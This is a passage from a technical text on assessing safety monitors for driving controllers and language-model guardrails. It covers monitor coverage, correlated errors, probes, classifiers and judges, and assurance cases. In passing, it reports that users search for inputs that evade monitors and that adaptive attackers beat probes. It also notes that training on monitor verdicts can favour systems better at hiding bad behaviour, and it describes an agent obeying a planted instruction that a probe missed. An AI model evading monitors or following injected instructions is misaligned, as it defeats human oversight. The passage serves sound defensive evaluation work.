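Assumptions about the same component tend to fail together, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If the forward sonar's image is blurred, the obstacle detector may miss an obstacle or report a false one, and its distance estimate is probably meaningless too. A cautious assessor can add up the probabilities of failure instead. With four relevant assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the proof applies with a probability of at least 96%. To reach 99.99% by this method, the four probabilities of failure could average no more than 1 in 40,000.

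Such precise estimates are hardest to obtain for the sonar networks because the vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, only the outputs of the sonar and the detector. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to derive confidence in perception from the networks' own calibrated scores, but those scores can be high even when the detector has missed an obstacle in the image.

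## Testing the monitor together with the system it watches

A monitor that provably raises an alarm in every hazardous state does so whichever controller drives the system. A miss rate measured in tests may not hold with a different controller, because it depends on the mix of hazards in the tests, and the controller determines the mix that occurs in use.

### The shortcut of multiplying two rates

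In the example of the earlier sections, showing that accidents happen at most once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of operation without an accident. Measuring the two components separately looks much cheaper. Testers could let the controller run for 1,000 hours, count about 100 hazardous situations, test the monitor on 30,000 simulated hazards, and calculate

$$\lambda_A=\lambda_H\,(1-c),$$

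where $\lambda_H$ is the controller's hazard rate and $c$ is the monitor's coverage. After an update to the controller, they would repeat only the 1,000 hours. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because the monitor's coverage depends on the controller.

Popov and Strigini (2010) explained in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* why the coverage of any separate checker has no definite value until someone specifies which program it checks. The checker receives each situation together with the program's output, so a new program changes the checker's inputs even if the situations stay the same. In principle, a new program can change the checker's coverage to anything between 0 and 1.

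Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of collisions with vehicles ahead but only 20% of collisions with cyclists from the side. In 1,000 hours, the old controller creates 90 vehicle hazards and 10 cyclist hazards. Of these, 9 + 8 = 17 end in accidents, so the monitor's coverage is 83%. Retraining the controller cuts the vehicle hazards to 10 but raises the cyclist hazards to 30. The controller now creates 40 hazards instead of 100, but 1 + 24 = 25 of them end in accidents. The monitor's coverage has fallen to 37.5%, although it still prevents the same share of each type of collision. An assessor who still assumed 83% coverage would expect about 7 accidents.

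If the cyclist hazards had stayed at 10, accidents would have fallen to 9. Popov and Strigini point out that an improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without adding any new ones. Retraining a network does not guarantee this.

The multiplication can also go wrong with a single, fixed controller. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the controller creates a hazard in situation $x$, and $c(x)$ the probability that the monitor averts it. Averaged over all situations, the probability of an accident is

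$$\mathbb{E}[h]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[c])-\mathrm{Cov}(h,c).$$

The covariance is negative if the monitor does worse where the controller does worse. Suppose 10% of situations are foggy. The controller creates 11 hazards per 1,000 situations in fog and 1 in clear air, an average of 2. The monitor averts 50% of hazards in fog and 99% in clear air, which averages 94.1% over all situations. Multiplying the averages gives 0.12 accidents per 1,000 situations, but the true figure is 0.56 because more than half of the hazards occur in fog. Testers have to weight each condition by its share of the hazards, not its share of driving time.

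Artificially produced hazards raise a similar problem. Popov and Strigini accept tests that expose a computer to stronger radiation than normal, because this makes faults more frequent without changing the mix of fault types. They see no such justification for inserting design faults into a program, since these may be nothing like its real ones. A trained controller's mistakes come from its design and training, so the 30,000 simulated hazards should arise from that controller's own behaviour.

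### A better controller and a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural controller in the driving simulator CARLA to convert sensor data directly into driving commands, and saved it at five stages of training. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. The monitor stayed the same throughout and contained no neural network. It used lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses, while the controller used other sensors. The monitor compared two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if one came too close.

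Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the run with the monitor, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If it had been able to brake earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The monitor's coverage is the share of the original crashes that its braking prevented. The table shows the results with twice the default number of vehicles.

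| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.2040 |

Between stages 2 and 5, training cut the controller's own crash rate by 26%, but the monitored car crashed 18% more often. The combined rate also rose at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%. Averaged over all four levels, it rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km. A prediction that assumed the monitor's coverage stayed at its measured stage 2 level would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low. From stage 1 to stage 5, the monitored car did become safer, and the monitor reduced the crash rate of every version of the controller.

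Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each figure comes from at most 600 crashes, so the 4% increase could be due to chance. The monitor's coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at every traffic level, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance.

The simulated car was immature and, even at stage 5, crashed about every 2 to 3.5 km without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists and do not estimate how common it is in real vehicles. Their method also leaves out accidents that the monitor causes, such as rear-end collisions after hard braking. They suggest that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor trigger risky emergency braking. Real vehicles could therefore have a problem that the study could not detect.

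### The same effect with a neural monitor

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar drop with a neural monitor. A simulated robot arm places a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) judges from the final camera image whether the attempt succeeded. This monitor detects failures afterwards rather than predicting them. Guan and colleagues kept the monitor fixed and trained the controller only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes.

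Training the controller raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The failure studied most closely was hovering, in which the arm still holds the cube above the tray floor. The monitor accepted 31.1% of the untrained controller's hovers as successes, and 50.0% of the trained controller's. Undetected hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts because hovers became much rarer. The whole system therefore improved, unlike in the driving study, but if the monitor's miss rate had stayed constant, undetected hovers would have fallen further, to about 0.5% of attempts.

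The miss rate rose because more of the hovers were below the rim of the tray, where the rim can hide the gap beneath the cube from the low camera. The share of hovers below the rim was 31% with the untrained controller and 53% with the trained one. The monitor's acceptance rates hardly changed. With the untrained controller, it accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. With the trained one, it accepted 90% and 5%. Applying the old rates to the new mix predicts a miss rate of 48%, close to the measured one.

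Testers can make this correction only if they know that the rim matters. In the original test images for this camera and task, every hover was above the rim and the monitor correctly rejected every failure, so an assessor who relied on that fixed test set would have found no misses.

Refitting the controller to all its attempts, successful and failed, raised the miss rate to 41.4%, so part of the shift did not come from learning from successes. Guan and colleagues note that their simple scripted controller uses the same height settings for failed and successful placements, and that a neural controller might behave differently.

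Training a system on its monitor's verdicts can make the problem worse. Guan and colleagues also trained controllers on the attempts that a monitor accepted. In one of eight settings, 15.4% of final attempts left the cube on the table behind the tray. When they reassigned the wrong verdicts at random, with the same number in each round, the figure was 1.2%. The difference was clear in four settings and uncertain in the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that even selecting the version that triggers the monitor least often could favour one that is better at hiding bad behaviour, although it expects the effect to be minor.

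### Errors that the controller and the monitor share

The driving monitor had its own sensor and used a different method from the controller. A neural monitor may instead share the controller's training data, cameras or network design. If both networks fail to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing, the controller creates a hazard and the monitor misses it.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the controller and the monitor misjudge a situation, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Both are wrong with probability

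$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each is wrong 1% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Controller's errors that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 40% |

A given correlation between the two networks' errors matters more when errors are rare. If each network is wrong once in 10,000 situations, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent.

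Assuming independence reduces the amount of testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on approximate independence between sensor systems to avoid more than a billion hours of test driving. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the assumption on simple image classifiers. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting weights had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still fell well short of independence.

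More recently, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one network on camera images and another on lidar scans from real driving, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera network missed 53.6% and the lidar network 39.8%. If the misses were independent, about 21% of objects would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was 31.2%. Distance explains some of this, since far objects are hard for both networks. But even within 10 metres, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with 2.9% under independence. The lidar network missed 15.6% of all objects in that range but 28% of those the camera network had missed, and 28% is the relevant miss rate for a lidar monitor watching a camera-based controller.

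These percentages show that using a different sensor reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. One likely reason some remain is that an object hidden behind another is hard for any sensor to detect. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), three camera networks and three lidar networks all did better on more visible objects. The percentages are not miss rates for hazards, because the count includes objects that are barely visible and may be irrelevant to the car's path.

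The design of the networks also affects how many errors they share. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined networks that detect objects in simulated street scenes and counted the errors common to all of them, which no voting rule can correct. One network, YOLOv8n, had an error rate of 19.4%. Adding a close relative, YOLOv5n, left a shared error rate of 15.6%, while adding FCOS, which has a different design, left 7.8%. Using only YOLOv8n but adding four more camera positions left 9.7%. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, likewise found that models with similar designs had strongly correlated errors, and that correlation was more widespread among language models, which all have similar designs.

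Separate hardware does not remove every common cause of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the positions of detected objects while every sensor still appears healthy, and software faults that delay or freeze sensor data before the system combines them. Avoiding neural networks does not guarantee independent failures either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of a program, and several versions failed together in 429 test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

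Designers can still reduce the overlap. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a car that compares several perception networks and excludes any network that disagrees with the rest. The comparison cannot reveal an object that all the networks miss, so the car also has a separate perception path without AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) allows the safety layer to use the main system's outputs only if they come from functions independent of the one it checks. A monitor for obstacle detection could then use the main system's lane detection, but not its list of obstacles. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) concludes that design diversity generally improves reliability, but that its benefit in a particular system is hard to evaluate. The assessor therefore has to measure how often the monitor misses the errors of the particular controller it watches.

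### Testing the pair after every update

Terrosi and colleagues' method provides that measurement. Testers run the controller without the monitor, record the hazards it creates, and repeat the same runs with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues reran the whole simulation instead of feeding the monitor recorded lidar data, so they tested the braking as well as the alarm. Testers can use recordings of real drives only to check whether the alarm came in time. Testers also need runs in which the monitor is active from the start, because its interventions can cause accidents and lead the system into new states.

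If testers run the old and new controllers on the same scenarios, they can list the scenarios in which only the new version creates a hazard. They can examine these first, since any increase in accidents has to come from new hazards or from old ones that have become harder to avert. Guan and colleagues recommend adding test cases close to the boundary between success and failure, such as a cube just below the rim. They also recommend reporting undetected failures both as a share of all failures and as a share of all attempts, since one can rise while the other falls.

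If the hazards have to come from operation, this test takes just as long with a better controller. If the example controller improves from one hazard every 10 hours to one every 100, the monitor is allowed to miss 1 in 1,000 hazards instead of 1 in 10,000. Testers then need 3,000 hazards instead of 30,000, but collecting them still takes 300,000 hours. Repeating this after every update is impractical, so frequent retraining depends on a simulator whose accuracy the testers can defend. Setting separate test targets for two redundant channels could also reduce testing, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires either an analysis of the channels' independence first or a statistical model that allows for dependence.

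Changes to the machine also call for a new test. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports tests of a simulated vehicle with a safety shield, a type of safety filter. When the vehicle's mass and braking force changed without an update to the shield, collisions occurred, mostly when the vehicle was heavy and its brakes were weak. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions in all the configurations tested, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

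Once the system is in service, operators should add every intervention and the controller's version to the records they keep for measuring the monitor's accuracy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends using such records to improve the design, for example by adding new situations to the training data. Each such improvement creates a new controller, which needs its own test with the monitor.

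The number of interventions alone can be misleading. In the driving study's heavy traffic, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per km at stage 2 and 0.31 at stage 5. An operator who saw only this 41% drop might conclude that the car had become safer, although its crash rate had risen by 18%.

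## Assessing neural monitors of language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many products now use language models as agents, which run programs, edit files and search the web. The language model is the controller, and the usual fallback is to stop its response. The harm might be that the model gives instructions for a weapon, or that an agent destroys a company's records. The assessor has two new problems. No oracle can calculate which texts are harmful, and some users deliberately look for texts that the monitor gets wrong.

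Most of these monitors estimate whether the text so far contains a harmful request or harmful help, rather than forecasting a future state. This lets the system stop before the user receives the rest of the text or the agent acts on it.

### Text classifiers, probes and judges

A text classifier is a second language model that developers retrain on labelled examples to output the probability that a conversation is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The training conversations are artificial and follow a written set of rules. The classifier reads the user's prompt first, then the response as Claude generates it.

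A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers in its inner layers, instead of the text. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, a linear probe computes

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot\psi_t+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$. Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations. For one model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against 8 billion for a small separate language model.

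The labels often apply to whole conversations, but the probe must give a score after every token. If two conversations start with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the points where the score is highest, which lets the probe score the opening as harmless without a penalty. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each request, action or explanation separately. Its probe monitors Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens.

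A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions and a text, and returns a verdict. It needs no special training, and developers can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. So developers often use a cascade, in which a monitor that costs little to run reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. For example, Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier.

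### Disputed labels and hidden intent

Harmful conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers produce many of their examples artificially. Of the conversations Alfano and colleagues used for training, 46% contain something harmful. Precision measured on such a mix does not carry over to deployment, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), two or more people independently labelled each of 225 prompts. Their agreement was 0.55 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts were deliberately borderline, so agreement on ordinary prompts is probably higher, but the alarm threshold matters most for borderline prompts. Language models that label data also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists examples, such as unsafe questions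 with safe answers and answers that are only slightly unethical.

Intent is even harder to assess, because the owner of a network and an intruder can ask for help with scanning it in exactly the same words. Nothing the monitor observes later shows which of them was asking, and a refusal removes the evidence of what the user would have done. Activations do not solve this problem. As Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain information about the user that the input lacks. A probe can only make existing information easier to use, or usable with less computation.

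### Guarantees that fail when users search for errors

Some users search for a monitor's weaknesses, which does not happen with natural hazards such as fog. They try many inputs and reuse the ones that evade detection, so the inputs depend on the monitor and change whenever its developers correct an error. Most of the statistical guarantees from the earlier sections require a fixed distribution of inputs, which this kind of use does not have.

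If a monitor detects all 30,000 harmful prompts in a test, the zero-failure bound puts its miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for prompts drawn in the same way. The bound does not apply to prompts in use, because a user who finds one that the monitor misses can send it repeatedly. Conservative Bayesian inference and conformal bounds on misses fail for the same reason, since the harmful prompts in use are not exchangeable with those used for testing or calibration. Importance sampling requires the probability of each input in use, which depends on what users discover next. Robust conformal prediction requires a limit on the distribution shift, which nobody can justify. Adaptive conformal prediction requires the true label after every prediction, but there is no true label for a user's intent.

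A test of misses can still compare two monitors on the same inputs, but it cannot bound the miss rate against people trying to cause misses. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

False alarms are easier to bound because honest users have no reason to search for them. An operator can sample benign conversations from real traffic, and the bound holds while the traffic, model and monitor stay the same. Gao calculates that setting a threshold with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, requires at least 59 independent benign cases. A limit of 0.05% would require about 6,000. One of Gao's tests had 23 such cases, too few even for a limit of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold.

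### Accuracy on real traffic and unfamiliar inputs

Anthropic ran its system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic throughout December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These figures count every flagged query, harmful or not. If nearly all traffic is benign, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, but the number of harmful queries the system missed is unknown.

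An average over all traffic can hide a high false alarm rate for one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier version, reports false alarms on 1.50% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26.05% of expert-level ones. Kramár and colleagues found a similar gap when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.09% of harmless security requests, so it would most affect people who defend computer systems.

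Kramár and colleagues also tested monitors on inputs far longer than those in training. The short harmful prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long benign inputs were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long harmful inputs contained a harmful request alongside similar code.

| Monitor | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
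| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.51% | 0% | 82.14% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

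The average score over all tokens barely changes when a short harmful request is added to a huge amount of harmless code. Using only the highest scores prevents these misses, but every harmless token becomes another chance for a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of harmful multi-turn conversations, about twice the judge's 13.51%. A design that handles one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore do badly on another.

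The Beam probe had the opposite problem, because Alfano and colleagues trained it on long agent sessions. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in such sessions, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 acting as judge, but its detection rate fell to 78.7% on isolated requests. Its false alarm rate depended even more on the kind of input. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, the probe flagged 5.73% of isolated benign requests but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions.

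The 93.1% is probably too high for harmful passages in general. A language model labelled the passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out every passage that did not get a definite label, which removes many of the hardest cases.

### Thresholds, updates and calibration

In one of Gao's experiments, an agent had read a document containing a planted instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The tester can observe this outcome by running the agent. The probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but a result of zero would have been unlikely if the probe's true detection rate were above about 8%. Two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate had false alarm rates of 18.7%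 and 20.0% in the test.

Each of these cases consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. For agents, the false alarm rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step. If each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

Updating a language model changes the activations that a probe takes as input, even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, then replaced the language model while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058.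 This can happen because adding the same positive amount to every score preserves the ranking but moves more benign prompts above the threshold.

Using stored benign prompts to reset the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. This method requires no new labels, but the operator still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the miss rate at the new threshold.

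The confidence of text classifiers is often unreliable too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine guard models, language models trained to check prompts and responses, tended to be overconfident. Newer ones still have this weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of the best-calibrated model. Even that model's confidence differed from its accuracy by almost nine percentage points on average. The paper separately counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which are especially harmful in a cascade because it passes on only the cases that look doubtful.

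*UniGuard* (2026) describes two corrections: temperature scaling, explained earlier, and contextual calibration, which gives the guard model an input without content, such as "N/A". If the model assigns even this input a high probability of being safe, the method adjusts for that bias when scoring real inputs. Neither correction keeps the scores calibrated when the proportion of harmful prompts changes greatly. Suppose that a score of 0.9 is correctly calibrated on data of which half is harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 prompts in use is harmful, and the two kinds of prompt are otherwise unchanged, the same score corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.09%.

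### Errors that language models share

One language model can check another only to the extent that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

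Shared errors also distort tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Likewise, when a language model labels the data used to test a safety monitor, misses that the two share can go uncounted. The same can happen with human labellers. The Beam probe is at risk because the same language-model procedure produced its training and test labels. An assessor should therefore have people label a sample that includes texts that raised no alarm.

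Different kinds of models can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, on grading essays, chatbot replies and similar material. Three language-model judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Cascades from Jev to these judges were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Taking the middle verdict of several judges brought no clear improvement either.

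A probe may complement a text classifier better than a second text classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers, and that the pair with the probe stopped more harmful responses. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Both results come from fixed collections of prompts, so the two monitors could make the same errors more often on inputs that users find later.

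### Checking a driving model's stated reasoning

Language-model judges can also monitor vehicles, where a judge's speed matters more. Some driving models output a planned path and a short explanation of what they are about to do. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect paths that contradict the explanation. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that plans 6.4 seconds ahead, in a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

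They labelled 150 explanations and paths by hand. An explanation was reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third failed, mostly because the scene did not support what they described. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. One person labelled most of the data. A second person independently labelled ten examples and agreed on all ten about whether the path matched the explanation. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, agreement was only 14 out of 18.

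The simplest monitor uses fixed rules. It translates about 200 phrases into standard actions, derives actions from the path's speed and curvature, and compares the two lists. Each of the other monitors uses a judge that rates the match from 1 to 5, and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues first gave the judges only the path, then added its position relative to the lane. The arrows in the table show how adding the lane data changed precision and recall, the share of contradictions detected. The times are medians for the rules and for the judges with lane data.

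| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 → 0.59 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.55 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.81 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge because, without it, a path along a curve can look like a sideways manoeuvre. In one example, the explanation was to nudge left. The car did move left within its lane, but the road bent right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial direction. The choice of evidence mattered more than the size of the judge, as the small Qwen model with lane data did better overall than Claude Opus 5.5 without it.

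Claude Opus 5.5 had the best precision, detecting 21 of the 26 contradictions and raising 4 false alarms on the 74 paths that matched their explanations. With so few contradictions, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 61% and 93%. At ten plans a second, the same false alarm rate would produce about one every two seconds.

At ten plans a second, each check must finish within 100 milliseconds. The rules easily meet this limit but missed 17 of the 26 contradictions. DeepSeek's verdict typically arrives more than halfway through the planned 6.4-second path, and Qwen's arrives long after the path has ended. Jev's median time is 102 milliseconds, so about half of its checks would be late, and about half of its alarms were false. These times exclude preparing the lane data.

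Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one. It can also require two alarms in a row, which raised Qwen's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut its recall from 0.88 to 0.60 on the 92 examples with enough history.

A contradiction is also only a rough sign of danger. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and two of these matched their explanations. Every judge with lane data flagged the other seven, along with 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. All of these results depend on people first removing the unreliable explanations. In a moving car, another predictor would have to do this, and the assessor would have to measure its errors too.

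## Making the case that the monitor is fit for use

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a hierarchy in which narrower claims together imply a top claim about the whole system. Each narrower claim rests on evidence such as measurements, proofs or operating records. Tests, conformal calibration and formal verification each support a narrow claim under their own assumptions. Whoever makes the case has to show that these claims together imply the top one, and state the assumptions openly enough for others to challenge them.

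### A short case for a reachability monitor

Suppose that a driverless shuttle carries workers around a factory site. A perception system reports the positions and speeds of nearby objects, and a neural predictor estimates from them whether the shuttle could hit something in the next 3.6 seconds. As in the earlier example, the controller creates one hazardous situation every ten hours. The fallback is an emergency stop and needs two seconds. The top claim could be:

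*On its fixed route, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 20 miles per hour, and with the tested versions of the controller and the monitor, the shuttle has at most one accident in 100,000 hours.*

The top claim is that at most 1 in 10,000 hazardous situations ends in harm. The case below divides this allowance equally between the monitor and the fallback.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
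|---|---|---|
| Data: the test hazards have the same mix as the hazards on the route | Records of 1,000 hours of driving, with about 100 hazards | Kinds of hazard too rare to appear in the records |
| Miss rate: at most 1 hazard in 20,000 brings no timely alarm | 74,000 simulated hazards without a miss | Errors in the simulator |
| Rejection: the monitor stops the shuttle when conditions leave the tested range | Trials on both sides of each limit on light, rain and speed | Conditions that no sensor measures |
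| Proof: near stationary objects, the network raises an alarm wherever the braking formula requires one | Proofs from two independently written verifiers | Worn brakes, and objects that the perception system misses |
| Fallback: at most 1 stop in 20,000 fails after a timely alarm | 74,000 simulated stops without a failure, and brake tests on the real shuttle | Loose gravel, or a vehicle following too closely |

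The figure of 74,000 comes from combining two uncertain claims. If the tests support each limit at 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. To reach 95% for the pair, each limit needs 97.5%, which takes 74,000 trials without a failure. A test of the whole system needs fewer trials, because 30,000 hazards without an accident directly support the total of 1 in 10,000. But results from separate tests can be reused. If engineers retrain the predictor, the evidence about the fallback remains valid as long as the alarms still come in similar situations.

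The doubt about the data is serious because the recorded hazards may not include every kind. A kind that makes up 1% of all hazards has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 recorded hazards. If the testers leave it out of the tests for that reason and the monitor always misses it, the true miss rate is at least 1 in 100, which is 200 times the limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt could overturn its conclusion, and they recommend that people argue against it as part of the assessment. By this standard the shuttle's case is unfinished. Its owners can look for more evidence, narrow the operating conditions or weaken the claim. If they can only show that the simulator fails to reveal a miss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazards, the case supports a claim of about one accident in 9,000 hours.

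Some doubts only become visible in service. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are run-time checks on the lesser claims in a case. For example, a car might have to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, but if many cars do, there may be a mistake in the design or in the case itself. For the shuttle, an obvious indicator is the number of hazardous situations per hour. If that number doubles, the case no longer supports the top claim, even if there has been no accident.

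### Trusting the network or the parts around it

Safety engineers disagree about how much a case can rely on claims about the network itself, such as the sub-claims on the miss rate and the proof. Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, a case should rely on these claims as little as possible.

Bloomfield and Rushby start from how engineers assure airliners. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type, which means about one in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot show this, so engineers also have to understand how the design works and why it should contain few or no faults, which makes each test more informative. If an assessor is already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a test without failures can support a prediction about ten times as long as the test. So 10,000 hours of testing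 could justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record of those hours could justify the next period. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety researcher Philip Koopman's criticism that this approach exposes the earliest users to more risk than later ones, but they reply that the risk is acceptable from the start.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, do not think anyone can have such prior confidence in something as opaque as a neural network. They would therefore surround the network with guards, components that check its behaviour at run time and intervene if necessary. They summarise this position as a preference for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI".

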